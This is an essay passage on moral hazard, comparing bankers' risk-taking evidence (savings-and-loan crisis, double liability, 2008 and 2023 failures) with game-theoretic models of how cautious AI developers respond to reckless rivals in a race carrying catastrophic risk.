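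In his 1988 working paper, Keeley tested this on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. He measured charter value as the ratio of the market value of a bank's assets to their book value, according to *Sources of Bank Charter Values*. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. However, investors also mark down a bank they expect to lose money, so risk may have caused some of the low ratios rather than resulted from them. Later studies of the link have had mixed results.

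The savings-and-loan crisis shows what can happen when owners have nothing left to protect. Savings-and-loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, often at fixed rates for 30 years. When short-term interest rates rose above 15 percent in 1981, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. Closing all the insolvent thrifts would have cost more than the deposit insurance fund had. Regulators instead lowered capital requirements from 5 percent to 3 percent, and Congress allowed thrifts to make riskier loans.

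An insolvent thrift's owners could have reason to take bigger risks than Boris. If his bank had assets of 90 and owed 95, neither the safe gain of 1 nor the gamble's 4 would make it solvent, so only a gamble with a larger possible gain would be worth anything to him. Between 1986 and 1995 the authorities closed 1,043 thrifts. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers bore $124 billion. Healthy thrifts paid much of the rest through insurance charges, after already having to compete for deposits against insolvent thrifts that offered unusually high interest.

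Rising interest rates alone caused part of these losses, so their total doesn't measure the cost of excessive risk-taking. Comparing thrifts with different types of owners is more informative. Benjamin Esty (1997), in *Organizational form and risk taking in the savings and loan industry*, found that thrifts owned by shareholders had more variable profits in the 1980s than mutual thrifts, which have no outside shareholders to profit when risks succeed.

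Older American law offers a more direct test. From 1863 until the 1930s, shareholders in many banks had *double liability*. If the bank failed, they lost their investment and could also owe its creditors up to the face value of their shares. State laws varied, so *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking* (Esty, 1998) could compare banks under stricter and looser rules between 1900 and 1915. Banks under stricter rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to add more when their net worth fell. The second finding suggests that liability discouraged troubled banks as well as healthy ones from gambling. *Does “Skin in the Game” Reduce Risk Taking?* (Mitchener and Richardson, 2013) also found that extra liability reduced risk-taking.

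States may have chosen strict rules because their voters or bankers were already cautious, which would weaken such comparisons. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, largely avoided this problem by studying bankers' marriages in New England between 1867 and 1880. Traditionally, a banker's creditors could go after property his wife had brought to the marriage. New laws protected that property, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers could therefore have different amounts at stake because of their wedding dates, which they presumably didn't choose with their lending in mind.

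Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital. They made more risky and fraudulent loans, were slower to admit losses, and lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the law had shielded the most property.

### When liability makes depositors careless

*Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018) found no such benefit in the 1920s. National banks had double liability everywhere, while state-chartered banks had it in New York but not in New Jersey. Anderson and colleagues compared the gap between national and state banks in New York with the gap in New Jersey, using only state banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve and so followed the same capital and reserve rules as national banks. Between December 1925 and June 1929, banks with double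 liability had no more cash or equity relative to their assets than banks without it.

Their explanation is that double liability also protects depositors, who then watch the bank less closely. Evidence from the Depression supports this. Deposits at banks with single liability shrank by an extra 2.75 percentage points every six months, and these banks had been paying higher interest all along. Double liability therefore gave owners more to lose but less reason to fear that depositors would leave.

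The result doesn't quite contradict the earlier studies. Equity and cash cushion a bank against loss, and a bank whose shareholders can be billed for more money has an extra cushion outside its accounts. It might hold the same equity as another bank and still be safer for depositors. The New England study also looked at loans and later losses, which are closer to what Boris decides when he chooses the gamble.

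### Did bankers in 2008 know they were gambling?

Moral hazard explains why a banker might knowingly take a bad bet with other people's money. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz (2011) examined whether American bank CEOs had done so before the 2008 crisis. If they had, banks whose CEOs had less of their own wealth tied to shareholders' returns might have performed worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence of this, and some evidence that those banks performed better. The CEOs also lost about $30 million each on average because they had kept their shares.

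The losses alone prove little, because Boris loses his 5 one time in ten even though the bet was good for him, and a chief who acts faithfully for shareholders should take more of the bets that shareholders like. The chiefs also didn't sell as the crisis approached, which is more telling, because someone who knew that the odds were getting worse would have tried to get out.

People lower down in the banks seem to have been surprised as well. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong, 2014) examined the home purchases of 400 people who worked with mortgage securities. These people were no better than lawyers or stock analysts at avoiding the housing market before it fell, and some had bought bigger houses near the peak.

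Executives could still have come out well ahead. In *The Wages of Failure*, Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann (2010) calculated that bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008 brought the top five executives about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns and $1 billion at Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that failed. People who are paid this much while their bets succeed have little reason to look hard for flaws, so moral hazard may have contributed to their mistaken beliefs. But most of the bankers of 2008 look more like honest optimists than an indifferent Boris, and convincing evidence of a housing crash would probably have changed what many of them did.

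The failures of 2023 look more like deliberate gambling, at least near the end. Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, in 2022 the bank removed its protection against further rises, and its executives' pay depended on short-term earnings with no adjustment for risk. When the bank announced losses in March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion in a day.

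Erica Jiang, Gregor Matvos, Tomasz Piskorski and Amit Seru (2023), in *Limited Hedging and Gambling for Resurrection by U.S. Banks*, found that some other banks had made similar choices. *Swaps*, contracts that exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, protected only about 6 percent of the assets in American banks against rising rates. The banks most exposed to a run by uninsured depositors had reduced their protection as rates went up. This improved their reported profits, but it also meant that shareholders would gain if rates fell, while creditors and the deposit insurer would bear most of the losses if rates kept rising. The trades are consistent with gambling but don't prove it, because a banker who sincerely expected rates to fall might have done the same.

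More than 90 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so its depositors had a strong reason to monitor its risks. They took little notice until the final days, and the government then protected all their deposits.

### What cautious banks did

A careful bank looks bad while the gamble is paying off. If Anna owned a bank like Boris's and invested safely, she would earn 20 percent on her equity each year, while he would earn 80 percent in each year without a loss. He would have a 59 percent chance of going five years without one. Few managers can keep investing safely for that long. Rajan observed that a fund manager who bets against a popular mistake loses customers unless the mistake is corrected soon. A manager who follows the crowd and loses can blame the crowd and find another job.

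Charles Prince, who ran Citigroup, described this pressure in an interview with the Financial Times in July 2007. He expected trouble when easy credit ended, but said that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about loans for company buyouts. In 2010 he told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a bank that stopped making these loans while its rivals continued would have lost its staff. By then Citigroup had needed a rescue, which gave him a reason to blame competition, but he had raised the problem before the crisis too, and not only in the interview. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* that Prince asked at a dinner in June 2007 whether regulators could order the banks to take fewer risks. Citigroup's largest losses, however, came from mortgage securities that its executives had thought almost riskless,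 so pressure to match rivals in taking a known risk doesn't explain them.

Fannie Mae, a company that buys mortgages and packages them into securities, copied its rivals after losing business to them. Its share of new mortgage securities fell from about 45 percent in 2003 to 24 percent in 2005, as Wall Street firms packaged riskier loans. In 2005, its executives debated whether to keep their existing approach or follow the market into those loans. The company bought more of the risky loans, and the government took control of it in September 2008.

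Some banks did better by waiting. Toronto-Dominion, a large Canadian bank, left the market for complex structured products in 2005 after its chief executive, Ed Clark, decided the risks were too great. It came through the crisis well enough to expand in the United States. JPMorgan Chase began cutting its exposure to risky mortgages in late 2006. In 2008 it bought Bear Stearns, with help from the Federal Reserve, and the banking business of the failed lender Washington Mutual. Its assets grew from about $1.6 trillion to $2.2 trillion that year. The purchases turned out to be more expensive than they had seemed, because in 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $13 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities, many of which the two firms had sold.

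People remember the banks that turned cautious at the right time. A bank that had done so in 2002 would have given up four or five years of profits, and a bolder rival might have bought it before the crash. *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance during Financial Crises?* (Berger and Bouwman, 2013) avoids looking only at successful banks by comparing American banks from 1984 to 2010. Small banks with more capital were more likely to survive and gained market share at all times. For medium and large banks, more capital helped mainly during banking crises, so a large bank may have to wait a long time to benefit from caution.

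### Which remedies worked

Capital rules make owners put more of their own money at risk. No regulator requires anything like the 26 percent that would stop Boris. The international minimum agreed after 2008 is 3 percent of total assets, with higher requirements for risky assets and for the largest banks. Most real gambles risk less of the bank than his, so lower requirements can still discourage some of them. Rajan thought that the usual capital rules did little about tail risks and might even encourage banks to take on more of them. If a rule measures only losses expected at least once in 100 periods, a bet that fails once in 200 can add nothing to the measured risk.

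*Bank Capital Redux* (Òscar Jordà and colleagues, 2021) studied 17 countries since 1870 and found that crises were no rarer where banks had more capital, but that economies recovered from them faster there. Capital seems to absorb losses better than it prevents gambles.

Extended liability has the best evidence of changing bankers' choices, mainly from the marriage study. With double liability, Boris would be careful if his equity were above 13, rather than above 26. The United States abandoned double liability after the Depression because shareholders resented the bills and the payments had not protected depositors well enough. Miller (2025) proposes restoring extra liability, simplifying capital rules, or both. The New York and New Jersey comparison suggests that if extra liability returned, regulators would have to do some of the monitoring that depositors stop doing.

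Regulators favor deferred pay, but the delay would have to be long to work. Suppose an executive receives a tenth of each year's profit, so the gamble earns him 0.4 in a good year and the safe investment earns him 0.1. The bank holds back each payment and cancels it if the bank fails in the meantime. If he plans to gamble every year, the safe investment pays him more only if the delay is at least 13 years, and banking rules have usually required between three and seven. Rajan, who recommended keeping part of managers' pay in their funds for several years, acknowledged that the partners of Long-Term Capital Management had large stakes in their own hedge fund, which still nearly collapsed in 1998.

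Deferring bonuses also fails to drive out the imitators. With his bonus deferred for ten years, the manager of the $100 million fund described earlier receives $43.3 million if the fund survives. Foster and Young call this his expected bonus, but their formula leaves out the 61 percent chance that the fund fails first, and the true expected value is about $17 million. That is still a good return for a manager with no skill, and he also collects management fees while the fund operates.

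Fines don't separate the two kinds of manager either. Suppose each must deposit $10 million, which he forfeits if the fund fails. The imitator has a 61 percent chance of losing it, so he will take part only if the fee exceeds $15.9 million. A skilled manager never forfeits the deposit, but he could have invested the money himself and made an extra $15.9 million, so he demands the same fee. Any deposit large enough to keep out the imitator therefore keeps out the skilled manager too. *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), the published version of Foster and Young's work, concludes that deferred bonuses and clawbacks won't stop the gaming unless investors can also see what managers hold and how they trade.

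### Why banking is the easier case

When a bank fails, the state can pay depositors and recover the money later. After the 2023 bank failures, the American deposit insurer charged more than 100 other banks about $16 billion to recover the cost of protecting uninsured depositors, so careful banks helped cover losses that others' carelessness had caused.

Insurers and lenders can also put a price on a bank's risk of losses. The US deposit insurer has charged riskier banks more since 1993, and lenders can ask them for higher interest. They get these prices wrong, sometimes badly, but even a roughly accurate price gives a bank a reason to be careful. Such pricing would not work for a shared catastrophe, because nobody would be left to pay a bill or an insurance claim.

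Bank failures are frequent enough to study. In *Failing Banks* (2024), Sergio Correia, Stephan Luck and Emil Verner examined about 5,000 American failures since the 1860s. Before failing, banks usually had mounting losses and depended increasingly on expensive funding, so supervisors know what to look for. Regulators would have no such record to help them judge Boris's untested AI.

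## Matching: what models of races say about copying a reckless rival

Without such a record, researchers have mostly studied AI races with mathematical models. A model can show which assumptions would make it sensible for Anna to copy Boris, but its numbers are only as reliable as those assumptions.

### A race in which each team chooses its own safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner can cause a disaster, so the danger is a frontier hazard.

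A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for *enmity*. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. For Anna, 1 − e is the same as w in an earlier calculation, the fraction of what she values that survival alone secures. A growth maximizer who values a destroyed world at 0 has an e of 1, because he also gets nothing from a rival's success.

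In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s, and one considers cutting its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains ε × s × e/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

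s = µ/(en).

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes complete precautions.

With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, both choose s = 1/2 and there is a 50 percent chance of disaster. With five teams, s falls to 1/5 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. Halving the enmity in the two-team race makes both teams completely safe. So does doubling µ, because capability then matters more relative to skipping precautions. Knowledge can increase the danger, since the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if the two teams with e = 1 learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well.

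### Adding a team that takes no precautions

Armstrong and colleagues don't include a team that ignores disaster, but their rules make it easy to add one. Suppose µ = 1 and Boris always chooses s = 0. If he wins, disaster is certain, so Anna gets nothing however little enmity she feels. To beat him, her capability must exceed his by more than s, which happens with probability (1 − s)²/2. She therefore maximizes s(1 − s)²/2 by choosing s = 1/3.

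Disaster would be certain whoever won if Anna copied Boris completely, but she would never win if she took complete precautions. At s = 1/3, she wins 22 percent of the time, and the chance that the race ends well is 7 percent.

This Boris is an extreme case because he destroys everything whenever he wins. His choice makes sense only for someone who scores a destroyed world as a draw or doesn't believe in the danger. A growth maximizer who scores a destroyed world as zero would take some precautions for his own sake. In the following table, which also extends the original model, Anna has an enmity of 0.5, and she and her rival respond to each other.

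| Anna's rival | Anna's safety | Rival's safety | Rival's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team like hers (e = 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| A growth maximizer who scores disaster as zero (e = 1) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 60% | 28% |
| A team that always chooses s = 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 78% | 93% |

Anna would take every precaution against a team like her own. She would give up about a fifth of her precautions against a growth maximizer who fears his own ruin, and two-thirds against a team that takes none.

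If survival secured 90 percent of what she values (e = 0.1), she would not reduce her precautions to compete with the growth maximizer. He would set his at 0.82 and win two times in three, with a 12 percent chance of disaster. But she would still cut hers to 1/3 against the team with no precautions, because she would lose everything she values if it won. How far she should match a rival therefore depends heavily on how much of what she values she could expect to keep if the rival won.

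### Three companies and a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race in calendar time. Three companies start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish when they have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest is used to serve customers.

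Going slower gives safety research more time to reduce the danger at each level of capability. Each company's research adds to the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize. A one-year lead multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5 but does not guarantee the prize.

A company will accept another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least a certain amount, which Gan calls the *hurdle*. Under a common rule chosen to maximize the companies' joint value, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month, which is just the cost of waiting for the money. If each company chooses alone but speed doesn't affect the prize, the hurdle is 0.75 percent, because each counts only a third of the danger it creates. Competition for the prize raises it to 8.3 percent, so each company rejects some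 delays that would clearly benefit the three as a group.

Racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they finish in 69 months, and the probability falls to 6 percent. If the rule may delay them by no more than 12 months, the probability is still 47 percent.

How much of the difference comes from the prize depends on what else has changed. If speed stops affecting the prize while each company still counts only a third of the danger from its own research, the probability falls from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement a common rule would bring. If each company first counts all of that danger, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest for the prize then accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average over the two orders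 is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, since a company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take more of it for the same prize.

These figures describe an assumed scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies devote half their computing power to research, then set the strength of the contest so that this would be their best choice. Nobody measured the 8.3 percent. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research making progress. If the companies learned nothing from it, going slower would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow them down.

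### What indifference buys in this scenario

A company that ignored the risk of catastrophe would put 95 percent of its computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, and finish in 14.6 months. Gan doesn't study how such a company would fare against more careful ones, but the formula for the prize gives its chances if the other two companies don't change their pace.

Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lead of 3.4 months over two racing rivals multiplies them by 1.29, so its chance of the prize is 1.29/(1.29 + 1 + 1), or 39 percent, compared with 33 percent with no lead. Rivals that keep to the pace of the common rule are 54 months behind, so its odds against each are about 59 to 1 and its chance of the prize is about 97 percent.

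| Pace of the two rivals | When they finish | Indifferent company's chance of the prize, barring catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe if all three keep the rivals' pace | Chance of catastrophe with one indifferent company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 18 months | 39% | 75% | 77% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 61% | 47% | 63% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 97% | 6% | 45% |

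Indifference to risk gives Boris little advantage in an industry that is already racing, because competition has made his rivals take most of the same risks. The advantage is far larger when his rivals are cautious, so a rule that slows everyone else also increases what Boris can gain by breaking it.

However, the 97 percent figure depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Gan also works through a milder case, in which that chance is 25 percent at full speed. With less danger, a weaker contest is enough to explain the assumed racing speed, so a month's lead improves a company's odds by only about 1 percent. The indifferent company then has a 34 percent chance of the prize against racing rivals and about 41 percent against rivals following the common rule. Whether recklessness brings dominance or a modest advantage depends on how much customers reward whoever arrives first, which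 this method can't determine.

### Slowing down alone

If one company in the 75 percent scenario adopts the common rule's pace alone, its rivals reduce their research share from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one the common rule would achieve. Anthropic took a similar view in its June 2026 report on self-improving AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would require several leading developers in several countries to stop, each able to verify that the others had done so. According to Fudan University's summary of the report, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

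Slowing down alone lowers the risk much less than a common rule would, but the risk still falls by 18 percentage points, from 75 to 57 percent. A cautious company might give up a lot for that. If Anna runs the company that slows down, her chance of the prize drops from 33 percent to about 1 percent. Suppose she treats the prize as all the influence there is and counts survival as before. Slowing down alone is then better for her if survival secures more than about 30 percent of what she values.

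Most of this benefit doesn't depend on persuading anyone. If the rivals kept racing at full speed, Anna's restraint would still lower the probability to about 61 percent, because the hazard is additive and her own research would no longer add much danger. In a race where only the leader creates danger, her restraint would achieve nothing unless the others slowed down too.

Rivals might not slow down when one company shows restraint. In Gan's model, they respond to a small act of restraint by slowing down only if the prize is large compared with what each company keeps without it. The prize must be more than three times as large for three companies, and more than eight times as large for four. With a smaller prize, rivals speed up.

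Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more hopeful about restraint in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, and they can all end up better off, according to an explanation from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026).

The race between two teams shows how a commitment could benefit even a growth maximizer. When both teams have e = 1 and choose s = 1/2, each has a 25 percent chance of winning with an AI that works. Suppose one team binds itself to complete safety before the other chooses. The other then does best by raising its own safety to 0.82, since it no longer needs to take such large risks to win. The committed team wins only a third of the time, but its AI always works, so its chance of winning with a working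 AI rises to 33 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to 12 percent.

The same commitment fails completely against a team that always chooses s = 0. That team doesn't respond, and a completely safe opponent never beats it. Anna therefore needs to know whether Boris is reckless because of the competition or would be reckless without it, and she may not be able to tell from his behaviour during the race.

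### Assumptions that change the answer

In some models, even a competitor that fears a catastrophe has a reason to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect their choice, because they would suffer it equally if a rival deployed first. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms also keep racing at an expected loss once there are enough of them. Staying out wouldn't protect them from a catastrophe, so they may as well try to win.

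This reasoning depends on the rival going ahead whatever Anna does. If her entry makes a catastrophe more likely, the size of the catastrophe matters to her again. Private liability can also change the result in the suicide-region model because it adds a cost for the firm that deploys, but it has to deter the firm before it deploys.

A leader may also take risks to prevent a rival's disaster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that gradually learn to use a dangerous technology safely. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that is far behind tends to give up, but one that is only a little behind and strongly dislikes its rival may gamble on a version it barely understands. The leader then has a reason to deploy early, to finish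 the race before its rival causes a disaster. It does not have this reason if a disaster would harm only the state that caused it.

In that model, letting the laggard catch up can make both states more careful, because each can hope to win with a version it understands. Better safety technology, however, can make a disaster more likely. In one example with low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both hold back if the chance is above about 20 percent. Reducing the danger of each attempt from just over 20 percent to just under 17 therefore raises the overall risk. In Gan's model, companies also race faster when safety research becomes more productive, but they lose only between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

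Helping a careful competitor can make a race safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a subsidy that makes computing power cheaper for one developer. If that developer counts disaster as a loss, a large enough subsidy can make disaster as unlikely as one likes, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy may make disaster more likely. Supporting a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduces the danger, but supporting one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often increases it.

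Sharing results might remove the reason to race. If every company in Gan's model published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But real companies publish late and keep much of their research private, and publishing would also help foreign rivals. Each company in Gan's model also chooses a single speed for the whole period, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can pause and restart.

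### The argument for staying at the frontier

Some cautious developers conclude that they should keep up with reckless ones. In 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development, it argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Responsible developers would also lose their ability to do safety research, according to the policy quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

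The argument rests on the assumption that someone else will build the dangerous system anyway. That may be true of a rival who is already committed, but racing can also prompt others to race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking such a race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma that is often used to support the assumption. If the danger is great enough, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and the difficulty is convincing each side that the other will.

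The argument also assumes that a rival who won would be more dangerous than the cautious developer. The effect of withdrawing depends on why he is dangerous. If Anna withdraws from the two-team race against a growth maximizer who scores disaster as zero, he has nobody left to beat and takes complete precautions. A real growth maximizer would still hurry somewhat, but a company alone in Gan's scenario would take 69 months, the same as three companies under a common rule. In that case, Anna's presence is part of what makes her rival dangerous. The case for staying in is strongest if he always chooses s = 0. Her withdrawal then makes disaster certain, while staying in lowers the chance to 93 percent, though she will probably still lose the race.

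Then she has to keep pace without losing the caution that justified her taking part. At s = 1/3 she has given up two-thirds of her precautions. A critic objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic now intends to keep pace with its competitors even if a release would be unsafe, and firmly commits to safety only when it is in the lead. A developer with such a policy might still be safer than its rivals. But if it is only somewhat safer, Jensen and colleagues' result suggests that helping it compete could increase the danger.

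A company at the frontier should also gain influence, since other developers may copy its safety practices if it succeeds. It can study advanced models more closely than a company without them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but finds limited evidence that these work in the long term. Restraint might also bring influence, if Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are right that rivals respond to a credible commitment to go slower.

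Finally, an extra competitor can speed up the race whatever its intentions. In Gan's scenario, two racing companies take about 28 months and have a 53 percent probability of catastrophe. Three take 18 months and have a 75 percent probability. If a cautious company joined the first two and raced as they do, it would have to reduce the probability of catastrophe by more than 22 percentage points in some other way to do any good. A company already at the frontier faces a different calculation, because its rivals may not slow down again if it leaves.

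## How suspicion and secrecy push cautious actors towards recklessness

A company may race only because it expects its rivals to race. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but thought it very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes this exchange and uses a mathematical model to explain why two firms that would both rather stop may keep going.

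### Stopping when everyone can see

In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed, and each decides when to stop permanently. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger is a frontier hazard, meaning it depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever, but once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built. The firms are growth maximizers because they care only about profit, but they still want to avoid a disaster because they would earn nothing after it.

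A firm that continues for another moment raises its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. Even if its rival stood still, the firm should stop once the hazard rate reaches the rate at which progress raises its profits. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, progress raises profits at a rate of 0.3 if the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, and 0.8 if a better product also wins customers from the rival. Competition can therefore more than double the hazard rate at which they stop.

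If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond this limit. Suppose Anna stops there. Boris sees this and stops too, because continuing is no longer worth it, even against a rival who has stopped. Anna can predict his response, so she can stop without fear of being left behind.

If Boris learns only later that she has stopped, she loses ground in the meantime and remains in danger because he is still advancing. When the delay is long enough, racing until disaster becomes an *equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own. When the delay is shorter, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first. They overshoot the limit by an amount roughly proportional to the average delay.

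### A rival who might never stop

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm could be rational or a "crazy type" that never stops. Boris would be the crazy type if he counted a destroyed world as a draw, or if he didn't believe in the danger. Neither Anna nor Boris knows which type the other is, and both may be rational.

In their numerical example, the hazard rate is 1 per unit of time while either firm is racing. If that unit is a year and the race never stops, disaster comes after about a year on average. The table below, calculated from their formulas, gives each outcome's value to a firm in years of its current profit.

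| Outcome | News takes 2 years on average | 1 year | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and the firm races until it learns this | 5.5 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| The firm stops now, and a rational rival stops on learning this | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

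Anna and Boris could agree to stop on a fixed date, but she would be tempted to keep racing until she had confirmed that he had stopped. With a two-year delay, checking gives her a payoff of 5.5 instead of the 10 she would get by keeping to the date if he is rational, but 1.2 instead of 0.7 if he is crazy. Keeping to the date is better for her if she thinks there is at least an 8.7 percent chance that he is rational. She could also stop first and hope that he follows, which is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 17.4 percent.

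These two figures divide Anna's levels of trust into three zones. Below 8.7 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even if both firms are rational. Between 8.7 and 17.4 percent, rational firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 17.4 percent, two rational firms can still fail to stop, but the probability of this falls quickly as trust rises. It is at most about 4 percent if each firm thinks the other is as likely to be rational as crazy.

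When rivals learn of each other's actions sooner, it is easier for one to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner. But checking on each other also becomes easier, which makes an agreed stopping date harder to keep.

| Average delay before news arrives | Trust needed to keep an agreed date | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
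| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% |

Suppose each firm thinks there is a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. With a two-year monitoring delay, they can stop together on an agreed date. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and they race to disaster. At six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and disaster is no longer certain.

Cooperation is possible in this example even when a firm is 91 percent sure its rival is crazy, but only because racing is close to suicide and the firms are patient, which makes cooperation unusually attractive. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, and the firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year instead of 10, cooperation requires much more trust under the same formulas. With a two-year delay, Anna would need to be 64 percent sure that Boris isn't crazy to keep an agreed date, and 90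 percent sure to stop first. Ordinary doubts about a competitor would then be enough to keep two rational firms racing.

The result also depends on the danger ending when both firms stop. If the technology they have already built stays dangerous, stopping avoids only the danger that further progress would have added. Fudenberg and Koh show that in that case a severe but constant danger gives firms no reason to stop, and that a higher level of danger can prolong the race because firms have less to lose.

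### Slowing down while safety catches up

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, their second paper on the subject, Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, pause and restart. Safety research and public institutions improve at a steady rate, which raises the level of capability that is safe. This safety threshold rises more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both are in danger, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. *Pacing* means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

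Suppose, using invented numbers, that at full speed a firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, while its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent. Safety advances at half that speed, the firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year, and the hazard rate is the same at any distance above the threshold. Racing together instead of pacing together then adds 12.5 percentage points to each firm's yearly profit growth, half the difference between 50 and 25. If the hazard is below 12.5 percent a year, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than safety, and they won't pace permanently.

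If the hazard is above 25 percent a year, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is slightly ahead can remove the danger for a while by slowing down until its rival catches up. Slowing down reduces its growth by 25 points, half of 50, so it is worthwhile when the hazard is higher than that.

Between 12.5 and 25 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 20 percent, pacing together is worth 5.7 years of current profit to each firm, and racing together is worth 4.0. A firm that starts level with its rival and slows down alone gets less than 4.0, because the rival still creates the danger and also takes the lead. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but each will pace only if it expects the other to.

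These limits are high. At a hazard of 12 percent a year, the firms would race despite about a 70 percent chance of disaster within ten years, because they count a disaster only as lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted the harm to society would find it easier to sustain pacing. Pacing also has to begin early enough. If capabilities are already far above the safety threshold, the leader would rather race on than spend a long time in danger waiting for safety to catch up.

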